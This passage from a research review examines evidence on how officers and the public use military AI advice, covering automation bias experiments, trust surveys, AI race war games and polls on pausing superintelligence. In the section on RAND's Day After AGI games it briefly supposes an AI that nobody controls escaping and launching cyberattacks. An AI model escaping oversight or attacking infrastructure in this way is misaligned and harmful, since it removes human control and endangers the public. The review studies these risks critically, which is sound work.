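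The existing measures of quality are much narrower. *WARBENCH* (2026) has three AI models grade military decisions against checklists written by experts in military law. The checklists cover, for example, whether an answer mentions a required constraint and keeps the use of force within acceptable limits. This could catch unlawful advice, but a country could still lose a war by following lawful advice.

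In *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (2026), 47 experts rated strategic scenarios out of ten. Scenarios written by people averaged 7.9, those by GPT-4 averaged 6.7, and those by a specialised model averaged 8.4. However, the specialised model appears to be the paper's own. Writing a plausible scenario is also a different task from recommending what to do in it.

Researchers would also have to decide what counts as good advice. Touchent designed his game so that a nuclear launch was always the best move under its rules. A test that scored models only on winning would give the lowest marks to those that refused to launch.

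## How people decide with AI advice and under race pressure

A model that recommends a nuclear strike does no harm if the official reading the recommendation rejects it. Researchers have begun to test how readily members of the public, cadets and serving officers follow such advice. Their experiments are relevant to the claim that states will rely on AI even where they can't check it. War games and opinion polls provide more evidence about rivalry, because they show what people do, or say they would do, when they think a competitor may get ahead.

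### Friend or enemy?

The largest experiment involved about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) showed them pictures of military aircraft and asked whether each belonged to their own country or an enemy. The shape of the wings and tail showed which. After five practice rounds, participants had ten rounds with only seven or ten seconds to look and some of the features hidden.

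In most rounds they then got advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as thoroughly tested and trained or as still in testing, and chose at random whether its advice would be right.

After getting AI advice, people with the least background in AI changed their answers about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so the figure for the best informed is the least certain.

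But changing an answer isn't proof of automation bias. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to listen to a supposedly well-trained adviser. Those who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. An official reading an AI's forecast of a rival's intentions may be closer to the people who were guessing, because he can't check the forecast against visible features such as a wing or tail.

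Harder rounds raised the rate of switching by only three or four percentage points. This suggests that a modest increase in difficulty doesn't make people give up their own judgement, but the experiment didn't test decisions made in fear of an attack.

### What West Point cadets did differently

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were also about 22 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could see enough of the plane to check the AI's advice.

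The public followed wrong advice in 9% of these rounds and the cadets in 3.9%. These percentages include the rounds in which the advice was right, which were about half of the total. The researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, the public followed it about 18% of the time and the cadets about 8%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI.

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the difference, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets were already better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right compared with 52% for the public. They also took part in 2025, three years after the public did, and the comparison group came from nine countries.

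The cadets were more likely than the public to say that AI had many benefits, but also more likely to worry about its dangers. On balance, they disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, whereas the public agreed.

People can also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's advice even when it is right. Both mistakes have contributed to deaths. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the Patriot air-defence system's automated tracking contributed to three deaths, after crews had become used to relying on its automatic settings. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

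In their experiment, both groups reportedly rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the easier rounds. This figure is probably much too high, and it makes algorithm aversion appear far more common than automation bias. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four-ninths of them, there would be about 524 rounds with AI advice. The analysis includes 516, nearly all of them, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who kept a correct answer that the AI had confirmed would then count as having rejected its advice.

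Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers said the adviser was thoroughly tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a person. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-judged trust, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to how often the advice was right. Even officers who respond sensibly to evidence of testing depend on the testing being good, and the Pentagon has halved the staff of its independent testing office.

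### Soldiers approving strikes

The best evidence on serving soldiers comes from two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, who showed strong signs of algorithm aversion. For the study, *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI system that the military uses for targeting. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces their summary of the experiments.

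Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than on information from AI. The gap was widest when the strike was likely to cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. He found no evidence of automation bias, though he warns that this is a single study with clear limits.

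This seems to contradict the Israeli officer who said he spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets. One of Schneier's readers suggested that people in the experiment may have behaved differently because they knew they were under scrutiny. They also weren't facing superiors who wanted more targets by the evening.

Kahn and colleagues offer another explanation. They think early reports that Lavender's operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the army's use of the system reflected how much uncertainty its commanders would accept. An army can rely heavily on AI even if its soldiers distrust it, because a commander can order them to accept its recommendations unless they see an obvious mistake. Experiments on individuals can't detect this kind of reliance.

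Comparing AI with human analysts also shows only which source people trust more. Suppose officers approved 80% of the strikes that human analysts proposed and 70% of those that an AI proposed, but 40% of the targets on each list were wrong. The officers would trust the AI less than the analysts and still trust it too much. More detail could make this worse if it persuaded them to approve more of the AI's targets without helping them spot the wrong ones.

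Even strong aversion to AI advice might not stop AI from greatly increasing the number of strikes. Shereshevsky imagines an army whose human analysts find 100 lawful targets a year, while an AI finds 50 a day. If officers rejected half of the AI's suggestions, they would still approve more than 9,000 strikes a year. He argues that armies have often held back partly because they lacked the capacity to attack everything the law allowed. His experiments didn't test this theoretical argument.

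The Australian Army Research Centre describes a project that placed people in realistic simulations and recorded what they did instead of asking what they would do. It too found that people may give no weight to an AI tool's information, contrary to what most researchers assume. The simulations covered only the use of lethal force. People may be less wary of an AI that drafts a negotiating position, because accepting its advice doesn't immediately kill anyone.

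### Does a rival's AI make officers trust their own?

If competition drives reliance on AI, officers should be more willing to use it when an enemy has it too. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, came close to testing this in October 2023 with senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The military chooses many of its generals and admirals from such officers.

Each officer read nine versions of a story in which the US Army used a new AI-enabled technology in a large war against an equally powerful enemy. Lushenko randomly varied nine features, including the technology's accuracy, the number of civilian deaths and which other country had adopted it. Officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which he converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

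| Feature of the technology | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Highest level of accuracy | 0.70 |
| Lowest level of accuracy | 0.59 |
| People share control with the AI | 0.68 |
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0.47 |
| Under international regulation | 0.67 |
| Also adopted by another country, whether rival or ally | About 0.65 |

Officers trusted the technology about equally whether the other adopter was China, Russia, an ally such as France or a partner such as Israel. But a rival's adoption can be a reason for caution. Some officers said they felt less confident if an adversary had the technology, and one reasoned that if China used it, China might also have found ways to counter it.

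This result is weak evidence against the idea that competition makes officers trust AI more. In every version, some other country had adopted the technology, so the experiment couldn't show whether officers would have trusted it less if no other country had. Every version also involved a war against a powerful enemy, so the officers may already have felt as much competitive pressure as they were going to before they read the other country's name.

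Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, reported that officers may approve technologies they don't trust, as one would expect if they feared losing without them. A general might rate his trust in an AI adviser at 0.4 and still put it into service because he thinks the enemy's adviser is a greater danger to him than his own. The argument for reliance requires only that officers consider AI less dangerous than going without it.

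Lushenko presents his results as evidence about strategic decisions, but the officers were judging technology that troops used on the ground, in the air or in space. An AI that advises a president on whether to go to war might worry them more or less. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, describes service members as doubtful about working with AI in such a war, although an average of 0.65 is on the trusting side of the scale.

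The officers wanted regulation, and international rules raised their trust by about 0.1 compared with no rules, almost as much as going from the lowest accuracy to the highest. One officer wanted strike systems to be more than 95% accurate if no person could be held accountable for them. A defence ministry that removes rules and shortens tests to speed up adoption could therefore end up with systems that its officers are reluctant to use.

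Lushenko cites a 2016 study by Michael Horowitz in which international competition increased public support for developing and using fully autonomous weapons. Together with Lushenko's own results, this might mean that competition makes people more willing to accept AI without making them trust it more. But the two studies differed in their participants, technologies and questions.

None of these experiments tested whether people delegate more decisions to AI after learning that a rival has done so. Researchers could test this by giving officers the same crisis and the same AI adviser, but telling only half of them that enemy commanders now act on AI advice without checking it. They would measure how long each officer spent checking the advice and how many planted mistakes the officer caught. To reliably detect a rise from 50% to 60% in the share who accepted a bad recommendation, they would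 need roughly 400 officers in each group. The Israeli study had more than 800 participants, so such an experiment seems feasible.

### Playing out the race

Unlike these experiments, war games include an opponent who responds. In Intelligence Rising, first developed in 2018, teams play governments and technology companies that are developing increasingly powerful AI. The teams decide what to work on and whether to compete or cooperate, and facilitators run the simulated world.

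*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on 43 games played over four years. An expert in eliciting judgements questioned the game's three senior facilitators about what they had learned. In their experience, races made the simulated world less stable, and international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Players repeatedly reached international agreements, but these were often fragile. Cybersecurity also mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could suddenly change the course of a game.

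The agreements suggest that people in competing roles don't necessarily treat a race as inevitable. Their fragility is plausible, since a team that has promised restraint still has to worry about what the others are doing in secret. But these are patterns facilitators noticed, so they can't be used to estimate how often real governments would reach or keep an agreement.

The game's purpose also limits the conclusions that can be drawn from it. Its designers wanted to explore possible futures and to make players more aware of catastrophic risks from AI. If the rules make unsafe AI disastrous, players who cooperate will tend to do better, just as assuming a large loss from catastrophe in a formal model favours restraint. A designer who thought alignment was easy could write rules under which racing usually worked. Having the same facilitators run many games makes the games easier to compare,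 but it also means the same few people decide which consequences are realistic.

Players' motives may also differ from those of real leaders. People who give up a day to learn about AI risk may be unusually interested in avoiding it. They may also take gambles that no president would, because losing a game has no serious consequences. The first effect would make players more cautious than real leaders and the second less cautious, and nobody knows which is stronger.

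RAND has run exercises called the Day After AGI games, in which players act as the US president's senior security advisers. In one scenario, a wave of cyberattacks hits the United States and the players don't know who is responsible. Their response depended heavily on whether they blamed a foreign government or an AI that nobody controlled.

This shows how a belief in a race could cause harm even if nobody decides to race. Advisers who had spent years hearing that China would do anything to win might blame Beijing for an attack by an escaped AI, and retaliate against a country facing the same danger. They could also make the opposite mistake, because a government could disguise its attack as an accident. Officials can learn from an exercise that they need a quick way to tell these cases apart, but they can't learn how often they would guess wrong in a real crisis.

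### What people say about racing and pausing

In polls, many more people favor caution than speed. In a 2025 poll of about 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, 64% thought superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Roussel and colleagues cite a Reuters/Ipsos poll in support of this finding. They also cite 2023 polls in which about 60% supported a six-month pause in AI development and 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction.

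The institute campaigns for a ban, so its choice of question deserves some suspicion, but other pollsters have found similar attitudes. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that wants the United States to stay ahead of China in technology, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. Only 9% preferred to develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules. The survey included more than 3,000 adults, so the gap is too large to be due to chance.

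But people who accept slower progress might not accept a Chinese lead. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, objected to the proposed ban on superintelligence because it would give China an enormous advantage if the United States stopped alone. Someone could want all countries to wait for proof of safety but still want the United States to carry on if China refused. The 64% figure would include that person, so it doesn't show whether Americans would support stopping alone.

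A pollster could test whether Americans' support for restraint depends on China by dividing a sample at random into three groups. The first would say whether the United States should wait until superintelligence is safe, the second whether it should wait even if China doesn't, and the third whether both countries should wait under an agreement with inspections. If support were, hypothetically, 64% in the first group, 35% in the second and 64% in the third, most Americans would favour restraint on condition that China joined in. The published polls that Roussel and colleagues cite don't show how large any such drop would be, but Horowitz's finding about autonomous weapons suggests that support would fall somewhat if China carried on.

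People's answers also depend on what they think the question is about. In Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country sample, about 46% agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while 43% called it dangerous and 36% sinister. Many respondents had little idea how AI works, and most had probably never thought about superintelligence. Someone picturing a better chatbot and someone picturing a machine that could defeat an army may both say that developers should prove it safe first, but they will disagree about how much proof to demand.

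Public opinion affects the race only if leaders respond to it. A voter may tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast and then choose a president because of food prices. Leaders also have information that the public lacks, and they bear the blame if a rival gets ahead. Private answers from ministers, generals and their advisers would be better evidence of whether governments will race. Such answers would be especially useful from China, where a handful of senior officials could change national policy without consulting voters. Horowitz and Kahn's sample includes people from Chinese cities, but how those people identify aircraft is very weak evidence of what the Politburo would do if it believed that the United States was about to build a superintelligence.
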